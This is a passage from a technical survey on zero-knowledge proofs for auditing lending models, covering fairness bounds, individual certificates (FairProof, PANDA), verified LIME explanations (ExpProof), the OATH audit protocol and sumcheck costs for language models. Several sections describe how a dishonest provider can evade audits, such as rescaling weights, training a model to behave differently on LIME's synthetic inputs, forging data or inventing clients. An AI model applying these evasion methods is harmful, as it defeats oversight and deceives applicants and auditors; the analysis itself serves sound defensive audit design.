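Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing a model's score with reference scores for public models of the same design, because fairer models got lower scores in their tests. But the comparison is crude, since the score fell by about 4% between the second and third Adult networks while the gap fell by more than 90%.

A dishonest lender can also lower the score without making its decisions fairer. The bound applies to the average number that the model gives each group, before the lender applies a cut-off. In the income example, the lender could divide the weight by 100, which would reduce the score from 1.15 to 0.0115. Everyone's number would then be very close to 0.5, but the applicants would stay in the same order. By adjusting the cut-off to match, the lender could approve and refuse exactly the same people as before. The same trick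 works on the last layer of a neural network.

FairZK's score could help an honest company compare versions of its model, but it is not a sound basis for a certificate about approval rates. Zhang and colleagues describe finding tight bounds of this kind as an open problem.

### Certifying the decision about one applicant

The demographic parity gap measures group fairness, which compares how a model treats two groups overall. Individual fairness requires a model to treat similar people similarly, whatever group they belong to, and a model can meet either standard without meeting the other.

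Suppose a lender ignores sex and approves everyone who earns at least 30,000. Changing an applicant's sex would never change the decision, so the lender treats similar individuals alike. But if 60% of the men and 45% of the women earn that much, the gap in approval rates is 0.15. Another lender might close the gap by requiring 30,000 from men and 26,000 from women. It would then approve a woman who earns 28,000 and refuse a man with an otherwise identical application.

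FairProof, published in 2024, certifies individual fairness for one query at a time. The certificate gives a distance, and the committed model makes the same decision about everyone whose data is within that distance of the applicant's, whether they are men or women. A larger distance means the decision depends less on small differences between people.

FairProof works on networks made of ReLU neurons, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. As long as the same neurons stay active, the network is a linear formula, and it is easy to calculate how far an input can move before the decision changes. But each pattern of active neurons has its own formula. A network with ten neurons has up to 1,024 patterns, and each additional neuron doubles that maximum.

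FairProof could therefore handle only tiny networks. Franzese and colleagues report that it takes about four minutes per query for a network with ten hidden neurons and 130 parameters, while the client waits for the answer.

*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) has since surpassed it with a system called PANDA, which avoids listing the patterns. PANDA builds on CROWN, an established method for calculating how much a network's output can change when its inputs vary within given limits.

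1. The provider and the auditor agree on an applicant's data and on how much each input may vary.
2. The provider works through the network layer by layer and calculates the range of numbers that can reach each neuron.
3. It encloses each neuron's behaviour between two straight lines. If a ReLU neuron can receive anything from −1 to 3, for instance, its output for an input z always lies between z and 0.75 × (z + 1).
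4. It combines the lines into limits on the final output. If the lowest possible score is 62 and the cut-off is 60, the model approves every application within the agreed range.
5. It commits to the weights and all these intermediate results, and proves that each follows from the ones before.

The provider chooses the lines outside the proof, where it can search for good ones with little computation. The proof has to show that each neuron stays between its lines over the whole range, which contains infinitely many points if the numbers are real. Zhong and colleagues showed that for S-shaped neurons such as the sigmoid, checking four points is enough: the two ends of the range and the two places where the curve has the same slope as the line.

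PANDA took under six minutes per input on one processor core to prove its statement for networks with 2.9 million parameters, and checking a proof took at most about 14 seconds. On FairProof's small network, PANDA took 35 seconds, about half as long as FairProof, though FairProof's proofs were smaller and quicker to check. The time PANDA needs grows with the cube of the number of neurons in a layer, which is steep but much slower than doubling with every added neuron.

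PANDA doesn't yet produce a usable fairness certificate. It proves robustness, meaning that small changes to the input don't change the decision. Its published form lets every input vary by the same amount, but a fairness audit would need a version that lets the applicant's sex take either value while income and the other inputs vary only a little. The prototype also uses proof components that lack the zero-knowledge property, so it doesn't yet hide the weights. Zhong and colleagues expect that adding this property would increase the proving time by only a small factor.

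The proof applies to the integer model, and rounding makes the limits slightly inexact. Zhong and colleagues tested the effect of the rounding but did not prove it harmless. They mention a rival system, Azkaban, that has such a proof but takes longer and produces much larger proofs.

Failure to certify a decision also doesn't show that it was unfair. The straight lines allow for more variation than the network has, so PANDA may be unable to certify a decision that is stable. Applicants very close to the cut-off will get a small distance from any model, because somebody has to be the last person approved. The auditor must therefore use judgement about lending, which cryptography can't replace, to decide in advance which differences between applicants should not matter and what distance is large enough.

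Certificates for individuals need no audit set, but nobody could use them to calculate the gap between men and women, even if every applicant had one.

### Which proof to choose

If a regulator has set a limit on the demographic parity gap, the lender should prove the gap by counting decisions on a fresh audit set. Counting is the only one of the four methods that measures approval rates directly, and it takes seconds or minutes for models of the size many lenders use. The other three methods prove different things and can supplement the count. For instance, a lender might offer an individual certificate to an applicant who disputes a refusal.

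| What the auditor needs to know | Proof to choose | Measured cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether two groups get approvals at similar rates | Count decisions on an audit set | 45,222 people: 5.4 seconds (logistic regression), 40 seconds (small network) | Covers only the audit set unless the auditor draws it at random after the commitment; slow for large models |
| Whether the provider followed a required training procedure or used only permitted data | Proof of training | From $282 for an image classifier with little loss of accuracy | The provider can forge the training data |
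| How versions of one honest provider's model compare, when no audit set is available | Bound from the weights | 47 million parameters: 343 seconds | The bound is too loose to limit the gap, and rescaling the weights can lower it |
| Whether a similar applicant of the other sex would have got the same decision | Certificate for one applicant | 2.9 million parameters: under six minutes per applicant, for robustness only | Gives no information about approval rates; may fail for fair decisions |

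## Proving that an explanation was computed correctly from the model that decided

A fairness certificate compares groups, so it can't show a refused applicant why the lender turned her down. She has to ask the lender, which has reason to hide anything she could use against it in court. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this situation with a cooperative one, such as when an engineer uses explanations to debug a model and gains nothing from misleading ones. The lender wants explanations that nobody can contest, and the paper argues that the lender can usually find some without breaking any rule of the explanation method.

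### How much choice the provider has

A complicated model's decision generally has no single true reason. An explanation method summarises how the model behaves around one person, which can reasonably be done in many ways. Bordt and colleagues applied four established methods to one decision by a model that predicted incomes from 12 attributes. In one method's explanation, the first attribute contributed strongly, while in another's the ninth had the most influence.

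Counterfactual explanations name a change that would have reversed the decision ("you would have received the loan with 3,000 more in income"). They leave a lender just as much choice. On a German credit dataset with 20 attributes, the researchers found more than 100 such explanations for each person, so a lender could leave out the awkward ones.

The explanation also depends on the choice of model. On a diabetes dataset, two models made the same prediction for 94% of patients, but their explanations could be quite different even for a patient on whom they agreed. Some methods also compare the person with a reference dataset. In a constructed example, changing that dataset from one group to everybody moved almost all the influence from one input to another.

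Cryptography can prevent the lender from choosing among these explanations when it refuses an applicant. The lender commits to the model, the explanation method, the settings and any reference data beforehand, then proves that each explanation follows from them. This doesn't establish which explanation is right, and the auditor still has to judge whether the method and settings are sensible.

### Why comparing explanations is not enough

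Without such proofs, an auditor or a group of applicants could pool their decisions and explanations and look for contradictions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how many decisions and explanations they would need. The paper treats an explanation as a simple rule together with a region in which the rule should match the model. To check an explanation, the auditor looks for other people in the region and sees whether the lender's decisions about them follow the rule.

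The sample therefore has to contain enough neighbours. If λ is the smallest share of the population that any explanation's region covers, the sample size needed grows roughly as 1/λ. When a region covers one applicant in 10,000, a random sample of 10,000 contains on average one person from it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that, in the worst case, no auditor can manage with a much smaller sample.

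The regions can be extremely small when the model has many inputs. In one of their examples, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model approves everyone on the inner and outer spheres and refuses everyone on the middle one. For a person on the outer sphere, any linear explanation is either wrong about at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, that is less than one person in a billion.

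The example is artificial, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that some methods give checkable explanations for tables with few columns. But passing the check would show only that the rules match the decisions, and rules that match can still be misleading. They conclude that auditors need more access to the model. A zero-knowledge proof of each explanation is an alternative to that access.

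### How LIME explains a decision

ExpProof, a system by Yadav and colleagues, proves that explanations made with LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) were computed correctly from the model. LIME uses only the model's outputs, so it works with any kind of model.

1. Invent n people similar to her by adding random amounts to her data.
2. Run the model on each invented person.
3. Give each of them a weight, exp(−distance² / σ²), so that those closest to her count most. The setting σ controls how quickly the weights fall with distance.
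4. Find a linear formula that reproduces the model's answers as well as possible.
5. Report the K inputs with the largest coefficients, positive or negative.

The fourth step looks for the coefficients w that minimise

(1/2n) × Σ πᵢ (f(zᵢ) − w · zᵢ)² + α × Σ |wⱼ|,

where f(zᵢ) is the model's answer for invented person zᵢ, and πᵢ is that person's weight. The first term measures how badly the formula reproduces the answers. The second is a penalty that pushes small coefficients to exactly zero, which keeps the explanation short. Statisticians call this kind of fit the lasso.

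A dishonest lender could interfere at almost any step. It could redraw the invented people until a harmless reason ranked first, raise α until an embarrassing input dropped out of the explanation, or use model A in the second step even though model B had made the decision.

### The ExpProof protocol

Before it takes applications, the lender publishes one commitment to the model's weights and another to a secret random number, r₁. The model's architecture is public. The settings of LIME can be public too, or the lender can commit to them. Each application then goes through these steps:

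1. The applicant sends her data and a random number of her own, r₂.
2. The lender runs the model and obtains its decision.
3. It uses r₁ + r₂ as the key to Poseidon, a hash function that suits proof systems, and turns the hashes into the random amounts that LIME adds to her data.
4. It runs the model on the invented people and fits the formula.
5. It sends her the decision, the explanation and a single proof that covers the whole calculation.

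The proof shows that the same committed weights produced both the decision about the applicant and the answers for the invented people. The lender therefore can't refuse her with one model and explain the refusal with another.

Both sides contribute to the key, as in the coin toss for audit data, because either could abuse the power to choose it alone. The lender could try thousands of keys to find a convenient explanation, and a competitor posing as an applicant might look for a key that reveals more about the model. Many applicants would use the lender's website, and if that website generated r₂, the lender would control the whole key. Independent software or a public source of randomness should generate r₂ instead, and the lender must not be able to request another value.

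Exponentials are hard to compute inside a proof, so ExpProof uses a public table to look up the weights for the third step of LIME. The proof shows that every distance-weight pair the lender used appears in the table. A second table turns evenly spread random numbers into ones that follow a bell curve.

The proof hides the model's weights, but each explanation still roughly describes how the model behaves for people similar to the one it covers. A competitor who collected thousands of explanations could learn a good deal about the model, and could use the proofs to confirm that they were genuine.

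### Checking the fit without repeating it

Software finds the best coefficients by adjusting them over many rounds, which would be slow to prove. In ExpProof, the lender does this outside the proof, and the proof checks only that the result is close to the best possible. Suppose there is one coefficient, and the lender has to minimise

(w − 2)² / 2 + |w|.

The expression is lowest at w = 1, where it equals 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. Because of rounding, the lender gets w = 1.1, which gives 0.405 + 1.1 = 1.505. The lender has to show that no other w would give a much lower value.

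It does this by supplying a second number, v, between −1 and 1. For any such v, |w| is at least v × w, so the expression can never be lower than (w − 2)² / 2 + v × w, a parabola whose lowest value is 2v − v² / 2. With v = 1, this gives a lower bound of 1.5. The difference between the lender's value and this bound, 1.505 − 1.5 = 0.005, is called the duality gap, and the lender's value can't exceed the optimum by more than that.

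The applicant doesn't have to trust the lender's choice of v, because the lender can't use it to make a poor fit look good. A bad choice lowers the floor and widens the gap. With v = 0.5, for example, the floor is 0.875 and the gap is 0.63.

The full calculation works in the same way, with a list of n numbers for v. If X is the table of invented people and y the list of the model's answers, both adjusted for the weights, the floor is

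v · y − (n/2) × |v|²,

provided that every entry of Xᵀv lies between −α and α. The lender derives a suitable v from the errors that its formula leaves.

The example also shows why the lender must fix α in advance. With a penalty of 2 × |w| instead of |w|, the best choice would be w = 0, and the input would disappear from the explanation.

A small gap doesn't guarantee accurate coefficients. In the example, every w from 0.9 to 1.1 has a gap of at most 0.005. The range can be much wider in LIME because the invented people are so alike. If an input varies by only about 0.2 among them, changing its coefficient by 0.5 shifts the formula's predictions by about 0.1, which can raise the expression by as little as 0.005. A lender could choose coefficients within that range to swap the order of two reasons. The maximum gap is a public setting in ExpProof, and an auditor should set it low enough that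 the order of the reasons can't change.

### Costs and fidelity

Yadav and colleagues tested ExpProof on three datasets about income and credit, with 14 to 23 inputs. The models were small: neural networks with two layers of 16 neurons, and random forests of five or six trees. Each explanation used 300 invented people and listed five inputs. These are the average results for the version of LIME that draws people from a bell curve and gives them equal weights:

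| Model and method | Time to make the proof | Time to check it | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, LIME | 1.17 minutes | 0.11 seconds | 10.4 KB |
| Neural network, BorderLIME | 4.85 minutes | 0.30 seconds | 18.3 KB |
| Random forest, LIME | 2.02 minutes | 0.14 seconds | 16.2 KB |
| Random forest, BorderLIME | 8.46 minutes | 0.44 seconds | 17.3 KB |

The applicant could check any of these proofs on a phone. A lender that refuses 1,000 applicants a day would need 19.5 hours to prove the network's LIME explanations one after another on a server like the one in the tests. Larger models would take longer, since every explanation requires proving 301 runs of the model.

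The researchers measured fidelity by drawing 1,000 new points around each applicant and counting how often LIME's formula and the model agreed. With 300 invented people, the versions of LIME performed about equally well. Dropping the weights made little difference because LIME's default σ is large, at 0.75 times the square root of the number of inputs. When the invented people came from a cube around the applicant, the farthest corner was only 0.2 times that square root away. The lowest possible weight was exp(−(0.2/0.75)²), or 0.93, so everyone counted almost equally.

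Using 5,000 invented people improved fidelity for all versions. But the reported proving times are for 300, and if proving time grows in proportion to the number of people, a proof with 5,000 would take about 20 minutes.

LIME is of little use to an applicant far from the cut-off. If the model refuses all 300 people around her, a formula that refuses everybody fits perfectly, and no input stands out. BorderLIME first moves away from the applicant in several random directions, in fixed-length steps, until the model approves. It then runs LIME around the nearest approved point it found. In the tests, its explanations were at least as faithful as LIME's, and with 5,000 invented people they were consistently better for neural networks. But they describe the model around an imaginary person who may be quite unlike the applicant.

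Step length matters because a long step could jump over a narrow zone of approvals. Yadav and colleagues propose using the stability radius, a distance within which no applicant's decision changes. For their tests, they tried six values instead of calculating the radius, and kept the smallest that led to a changed decision for all 50 test applicants. PANDA, the robustness system by Zhong and colleagues, could certify such a radius for one applicant at a time, but this can't establish a minimum for everyone who might apply.

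### Models trained to give harmless explanations

ExpProof guarantees that the lender ran LIME correctly on the committed model, but the proof would also be valid for a misleading explanation. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a provider can train a model to make biased decisions and still produce innocuous explanations, usually by adding a term to the training objective that rewards such explanations.

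LIME is open to this attack because it runs the model on invented people. As Bordt and colleagues note, a provider can change its model's outputs for unrealistic inputs without affecting any real decision. ExpProof adds random amounts to every input, so if the lender codes men as 0 and women as 1, an invented person may have a value of 0.87 for sex. A few neurons are enough to detect such values. The lender could therefore train a network that lowers the scores of women when the value is exactly 1 and uses only income when it is a fraction. The network would apply the discriminatory rule to every real woman but the income rule to nearly all the invented people. The lender could then prove that LIME gave income as the main reason for refusing a woman.

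Rounding the invented values to permitted ones would remove this giveaway, but a model might still detect combinations that hardly ever occur, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job.

Counting decisions on a fresh audit set is a better defence, because the set consists of realistic applications that the model has to treat like real ones. The count would expose the rule against women but miss a bias that the auditor didn't measure, such as a penalty for people from a particular district. A harmless explanation could hide that bias from the applicants too.

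Bordt and colleagues go further and advise an examiner who can query the model to ignore the provider's explanations and test its decisions directly. This is good advice for an auditor, but an applicant can't run such tests. The proof at least assures her that the reason she was given wasn't invented or taken from another model.

### Whether a proof of training would help

Yadav and colleagues regard a proof of training as the remedy for models built to give innocent explanations. If the auditor has approved a standard training procedure, the proof would rule out an extra term in the objective. But the lender could get the same effect by adding thousands of artificial training records that look like LIME's invented people and labeling them by income alone. The standard procedure would then train the model to judge such inputs by income.

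Luck and colleagues showed that a model trained honestly on forged data can pass audits of accuracy and fairness. They did not try their attack on explanations, but under their threat model, the provider can replace all its training data, and there is little reason to expect explanations to be harder to manipulate than accuracy.

An auditor who could read the training data would notice invalid values, such as a person's sex recorded as 0.87. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of Garg and colleagues' work on proofs of training, the auditor's first task is to inspect the dataset, but companies are unwilling to allow this. If the data is kept secret, further proofs have to replace the inspection, for example that every record contains only permitted values and carries a real borrower's signature.

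Even with genuine data, a lender could train 50 models honestly and keep the one with the most convenient explanations. Preventing this would require the lender to commit to its training settings and random numbers before training, and the auditor to limit the number of attempts. If all these conditions were met, a proof of training would make the attack much harder.

### Shapley values and counterfactuals

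The main alternative to LIME is SHAP, which uses Shapley values to divide the difference between an applicant's score and a typical score among her inputs. Suppose a typical applicant scores 50. Changing only the income to this applicant's lowers the score to 44, changing only the debts lowers it to 48, and changing both lowers it to 38. Her income therefore lowers the score by 6 if it is changed first and by 10 if it is changed second, so its Shapley value is the average, −8. The value for her debts is −4, and the two values add up to the full difference of −12.

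With 20 inputs, there are over a million combinations to consider. *Verified SHAP* (2026) notes that the exact calculation is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to a complex logical puzzle. Its algorithm finds guaranteed bounds on the exact values for a neural network, but is still slow for some networks. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) also concerns explanations with formal guarantees. Neither paper hides the model from the person who checks the result.

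Other recent systems protect secret data but solve different problems. *ZK-Value* (2026) proves in zero knowledge that Shapley scores were computed correctly, but these scores measure the value of each training record, which helps in paying data suppliers. *XorSHAP* computes SHAP values for decision-tree models under secure computation, but does not produce a zero-knowledge proof that an applicant could check later.

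ExpProof's methods could probably be adapted to an approximate version of SHAP that averages over random orders of the inputs. The two sides would generate the orders jointly, and the lender would prove that it ran the model correctly each time. The lender would also have to commit to the reference data, because the scores depend on which input values that data treats as typical.

Counterfactuals are much easier to prove. If the lender tells the applicant that 3,000 more in income would have been enough, it has to prove only two runs of the committed model, one that refuses her actual application and one that approves the changed version. Proving that no smaller increase would have worked is harder, because the proof must cover every amount below 3,000. A version of PANDA that varied only income might show that an increase of up to 2,900 would have made no difference.

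The lender can still choose the least embarrassing counterfactual. But as long as the changed application is realistic, the lender gains nothing by having the model treat unrealistic inputs differently, and the applicant can act on the explanation. If she reapplies with the higher income and nothing else has changed, the committed model must approve her application. This holds only until the lender replaces the model, so the explanation should include the date its commitment expires.

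## Step four: tying each live decision to the audited model

The fairness certificate covers the model committed to in com. It would still be valid if the lender's servers were running model B, so someone has to check live decisions against the commitment. The lender can attach a proof to every decision, or both sides can sign a record of each decision and the auditor can later check a random sample of the records.

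### A proof with every answer

In the design that Luck and colleagues describe, each client receives a proof of inference with the decision. The applicant's software takes com from the public registry and checks the auditor's signature and the expiry date. It then checks that the proof is valid for this com, her application and the decision she received. If every check passes, she knows that the audited model decided her case, even if no other client checks their proof.

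The drawback is that the proofs take a long time to make. Using Mystique, a proof system from 2021, Franzese and colleagues put the time at 5.9 seconds per answer for an image classifier with 62,000 parameters and 333 seconds for ResNet-50, which has 23.5 million. Proving a million answers from the larger ResNet-101 would take 17 years of computing. The design is therefore too slow for any service that runs a large network and has to answer at once, but these figures don't rule it out for most lenders. The FairZK experiments showed that proofs for small models are fast, although proving decisions one at a time would take longer than proving them together.

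Some recent designs reduce the computation needed for each proof by checking only part of the model's computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider proves only the values along a random path through the network, from an output back to the inputs. In tests, every path exposed a switched model. But a path passes through only one neuron in each layer, so if the provider alters a single neuron in a layer of N, one path detects the change with probability at most 1/N. With a layer of 4,096, the client would need about 19,000 independent paths for a 99% chance of detection. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) has the provider record and hash the numbers that pass between blocks of layers. The client then recomputes one block inside trusted hardware. If one block in 20 is false, a single check has a 1-in-20 chance of finding it.

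### Signing now and proving later

OATH, whose first phase certified the gap on an audit set, keeps the proofs out of the lender's exchanges with clients. In the second phase, the lender answers clients' applications, and both sides leave hashes and digital signatures as evidence that the auditor can use later. Only the holder of a secret key can make a digital signature, but anyone can check it.

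1. The applicant and the lender jointly toss coins to produce a random string, r.
2. She sends her application q with her signature on q and r.
3. The lender checks the signature and runs the model, which gives the decision o.
4. It sends her o with its own signature on q, r and o.
5. Her software checks that signature, computes the hash H(q, r, o) and sends it to the auditor. If the auditor is offline, it can post the hash on a public server.

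The string r supplies the random numbers for models that need them. It also hides the committed value, as in any hash commitment, so it has to be long even if the model uses no randomness.

This exchange took about 0.23 seconds per query on a laptop, mostly to send messages back and forth. The time doesn't depend on the model because nobody proves anything yet.

### Counting everyone and checking a sample

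The third phase is the audit. It might take place once a month, and it involves only the lender and the auditor.

1. The lender commits to every record (q, r, o).
2. It counts approvals with the same hidden counters as in the first phase, and proves that the gap over all the records is at most θ.
3. The two sides draw v men and v women at random.
4. For each person drawn, the lender proves that the committed model gives o for q and r. This is the correctness check.
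5. It also proves that H(q, r, o) equals the hash that the auditor received from that client. This is the consistency check.

Suppose the lender has been using model B. If it records B's decisions, the count shows a gap of 0.15 and the correctness check also fails. If it records the decisions that model A would have made, the hashes don't match, because the applicants hashed the decisions they were given. The two models disagree about at least 130 women in every 1,000, so fewer than one in 1,000 audits that sampled 50 women would miss all the false records.

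The auditor can't pick men and women from a list because the records are hidden. The lender announces how many men and women there are, and the auditor sends a randomly ordered list of numbers for each group. Inside the proof, each person receives the next number on their group's list, and those with numbers up to v enter the sample. For example, if five men receive the numbers 4, 1, 5, 2 and 3, and v is 2, the second and fourth men enter the sample. The auditor learns the size of each group and which hashes belong to the sample, though a somewhat slower version also hides the sample.

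Sampling each group separately makes falsified decisions in small groups easier to catch. If only 10,000 of a million applicants are women, the lender can move women's approval rate by 0.01 by falsifying 100 of their decisions. A sample of 7,600 from all applicants would miss all 100 about 47% of the time, while a sample of 3,800 from the women alone would practically never miss them all.

### The detection bound

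Let e be the hidden shift, meaning the difference between the gap that the lender's records show and the gap that honest records would have shown. Reversing one man's decision moves the men's approval rate by one divided by the number of men, and the same holds for women. To shift the gap by e, the lender therefore has to falsify a share of the men's records and a share of the women's that add up to at least e, so in one of the groups the share is at least e/2. The chance that v random draws from that group all miss is at most (1 − e/2)^v. The auditor catches the lender with probability of at least

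1 − (1 − e/2)^v.

| Hidden shift e | Chance of escape, v = 1,000 | Chance of escape, v = 3,800 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.67% | 5.3 in a billion |
| 0.005 | 8.2% | 0.0074% |
| 0.0025 | 29% | 0.86% |

The OATH paper at one point mistakenly gives the figure of 5.3 in a billion for v = 1,000. The figure applies to the paper's experiments, which check 7,600 queries in total, or 3,800 per group.

The bound is conservative for a lender that only reverses decisions. Such a lender has to escape detection in both samples, so its chance of escape is at most the square of the figure in the table, however it divides the false records between men and women. For e = 0.01 and v = 1,000, that chance is at most 0.0044%.

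None of this protects an individual applicant. If the lender serves 500,000 women and wrongly refuses one of them with model B, an audit that samples 3,800 women has a 0.76% chance of finding her record. A proof with every answer would expose the lie as soon as she checked hers.

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Online Fairness* (Rathi, O’Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2026), a student project at MIT, extends the audit to individual fairness. One version compares every pair of similar applicants and requires the same decision for both. A million applicants make about 500 billion pairs, so this version suits only small batches. Its detection bound is 1 − (1 − √e)^v, where e is the share of pairs whose result the provider has changed and v is the number of answers checked. This bound is too optimistic. It assumes that the provider must falsify a share √e of the answers, but fewer can be enough, because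 one false answer can affect the comparison with every other applicant. The chance of escaping detection can therefore be as high as about (1 − e)^(v/2). For e = 0.01 and v = 1,000, that is 0.66%, whereas the paper's formula makes it practically zero.

### Who is to blame when a check fails

If the correctness check fails, the lender is at fault, because its record contains a decision that the committed model didn't make. A failed consistency check is harder to interpret. The lender may have altered the record, or an applicant angry about a refusal may have sent the auditor a false hash.

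The signatures can settle most such disputes. The auditor asks the applicant to reveal q, r and o with the lender's signature on them. If the signature is valid and the three values give her hash, the lender signed one thing and recorded another. If she can't produce them, her hash was false. She also can't pretend to have sent a different application, because the lender holds her signature on q and r. But, as Rathi and colleagues note, the applicant has to reveal her query, so if the lender cheated her, she must show the auditor her finances to prove it.

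The lender's evidence is incomplete because she never signs o. If she sends a false hash and then can't be reached, the lender can prove what she asked but not what it answered. Having her sign the final hash and give the lender a copy would fix this. The lender could then compare the hash with its own record immediately and object while she can still be reached.

### What an audit costs

With 7,600 records to check, the audit took about 5,000 seconds (83 minutes) on a laptop for logistic regression on each of five datasets. For a small neural network, it took between 5,600 and 7,400 seconds. The consistency check takes most of the time because hashing inside a proof is slow. The count over all the records takes little time by comparison.

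At that rate, each checked record takes about two-thirds of a second. A lender that makes 1,000 decisions a day could have all of them checked in about 11 minutes of computing, which would catch every false record. A million records would take little more than a week. Sampling is therefore convenient for small models but not necessary.

For large networks it is necessary. The figures here are estimates based on Mystique's speed, because nobody ran these audits. Franzese and colleagues estimate that the lender would spend 6.1 seconds per query outside the live service for ResNet-50 and 9.7 seconds for ResNet-101, if the time for the first certificate and one audit is spread over a million queries. Proving the 7,600 sampled answers of ResNet-101 would alone take about 47 days, though clients would still wait only 0.23 seconds.

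### Fake and colluding clients

OATH assumes that every client is real, and that clients, provider and auditor don't collude. A lender that invents clients can hide a gap in approval rates. Suppose it has already got model B certified with forged data, and 10,000 men and 10,000 women then apply. B approves 6,000 of the men and 4,500 of the women. The lender adds 2,000 fictitious men whose finances are so poor that the model refuses them all. The men's approval rate drops from 0.60 to 0.50, the gap drops from 0.15 to 0.05, and the lender passes at θ = 0.05. Every record in this audit is correct and matches its hash, so a larger sample wouldn't expose the fraud.

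Someone other than the lender must therefore confirm that each signing key belongs to a real person. Segal and colleagues' 2020 design already included signed identity certificates, along with a certificate that the regulator issues for the model.

Real applicants can also end up colluding without knowing it. If the lender's own website creates the keys and computes the hashes, it can show a woman model B's refusal and send the auditor a hash of model A's approval. The applicant's software therefore has to come from someone other than the lender, and it needs access to the whole input. Lenders usually add credit bureau data to what the applicant typed in, so either the lender would have to show her that data before she signs, or the bureau would have to sign its part.

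### False group labels

The count is accurate only if the labels are. OATH relies on outside mechanisms, such as legal penalties for false statements on a loan application, to keep clients honest about their data. Mislabeling people by mistake also matters, because it makes the groups look more alike. If the groups are equally large and a third of the people in each have the wrong label, model B's gap of 0.15 shrinks to 0.05 in the records.

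The lender can also change group labels itself. The OATH paper claims to prove that the detection bound still holds in this case, but the bound can fail when one group is much larger than the other. In the earlier example of a million applicants, 10,000 are women, and model B approves 4,500 of them. If the lender relabels 218 of the refused women as men, the women's approval rate rises from 0.45 to 0.46. The false records are then among about 990,000 men, and a sample of 3,800 men misses all of them about 43% of the time, although the bound puts this probability at 5.3 in a billion at most. To prevent this, clients could send their group label to the auditor along with the hash. The auditor could then draw each sample from its own list, though it would learn which group each hash belongs to.

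### Decisions that never reach the auditor

If a client sends no hash, the auditor has nothing to compare the lender's record with. This does little harm if the clients who send no hash are a random selection. But a lender that can tell who uses the auditing software, for instance because the others apply by telephone, can use model A for those who do and model B for everyone else.

A public log would make omissions easier to spot. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) proposes one for a network that runs AI jobs on many people's computers. Both sides sign a receipt for each job, and the operator enters it in a log that nobody can rewrite. After the deadline for entries, a public source publishes a random number. Anyone can hash this number together with a receipt, and if the result falls below a fixed limit, that job goes to an auditor. The operator can't choose which jobs are audited,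 and a client whose receipt is missing from the log can prove it. A lender could use the same arrangement, with zero-knowledge proofs for the records that the random number selects, though somebody would still have to look for missing receipts.

The auditor can also test the provider by posing as an ordinary user. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), a design for language models, the provider sends each reply with a commitment to the scores the model used to choose its words. Once the auditor has the replies to its queries, it identifies itself and demands a proof. The provider can't change the scores because it has already committed to them. If a lender used model B for a tenth of its applicants and each test could detect B, 44 tests would give a 99% chance of catching the lender. But identity checks strict enough to block fake applicants created by the lender would also block the auditor's, unless the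 body that issues the identities cooperates.

Other decisions are made outside the system. A loan officer may overrule an approval, and the lender may show its advertisements mainly to men or discourage women from applying. An applicant who holds a signed approval can use it as evidence. A regulator could also require a signed record for every refusal, which would make any unsigned refusal a violation. Signed records don't cover people who never apply.

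### Continuous checking or a single certificate

Of the nine schemes that Luck and colleagues reviewed, only FairProof and OATH require checks for as long as the model is in use. The others certify it once, before launch. Proofs of inference can then show that the provider still uses the certified model, but not that the model is still fair when the population changes. Suppose layoffs hit an industry that employs mostly women, and model A's approvals fall from 580 women in 1,000 to 500. The gap grows from 0.02 to 0.10, yet each applicant would still receive a valid proof that the audited model decided her case. Of these checks, only the count over all live decisions would detect the change.

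Continuous checking has the opposite weakness, because it finds unfairness only after it has harmed people. More frequent audits shorten the delay but make chance differences more of a problem. If model A's true gap is 0.02 and the limit is 0.05, an audit of 1,000 men and 1,000 women will measure a gap above the limit about 9% of the time by chance. With 10,000 of each, this happens about once in 100,000 audits. A small lender might therefore check its records for model switching every day but compute the gap only once or twice a year.

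A lender should get a certificate based on a fresh audit set, which protects the first applicants, and also keep signed records from the first day, which show whether it really uses that model and whether its decisions are still fair. If the model is small, the lender can have every record checked and give a proof to anyone who asks. With a large model it has to rely on samples, which can show that nearly all its decisions came from the audited model but can't assure any one applicant that hers did.

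## What proofs cost for large language models

A language model performs roughly one multiplication per weight for every token it processes. In *NanoZK*, Wang (2026) counts more than 100 million multiplications in one pass of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. A model with 32 billion weights performs about 130 trillion to read a loan file of 4,096 tokens.

General-purpose proof systems turn each multiplication into a constraint, an equation such as a × b = c that the proof must show holds. Wang estimates that a proof of GPT-2 built this way would have more than a billion constraints. Proof systems for larger models use the sumcheck protocol to avoid creating a constraint for each multiplication, and most of their remaining computation comes from the steps between the multiplications.

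### The sumcheck protocol

Sumcheck lets an auditor verify a sum with a huge number of terms without adding them up. Suppose the provider claims that the numbers 1, 3, 4 and 10 add up to 18. Both sides first write the numbers as values of a polynomial,

g(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3y + 4xy,

which gives the four numbers when x and y are each 0 or 1.

1. The provider adds up the two cases for y and sends the result, g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) = 5 + 8x.
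2. The auditor checks that the values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 5 and 13, add up to 18. It then picks a random x, say 6, for which the formula gives 53.
3. The provider sends g(6, y) = 13 + 27y.
4. The auditor checks that the values at y = 0 and y = 1, which are 13 and 40, add up to 53. It picks a random y, say 2, which gives 67.
5. The auditor calculates g(6, 2) and checks that it is 67.

A provider that claimed a total of 20 would have to start with a false formula, such as 7 + 6x, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 20. This formula matches the true one only at x = 1. At x = 6 it gives 43 instead of 53, so the provider has to defend another false claim in the next round, and the last check exposes it. The false total goes undetected only if the auditor picks a point where a false formula and the true one agree. In Sable, Solberg's proof system, the random numbers are drawn from about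 2^124 possible values.

A sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds, because each round halves the number of terms. At the end, the auditor needs one value of g. The provider supplies it with a polynomial commitment, so the weights can stay hidden.

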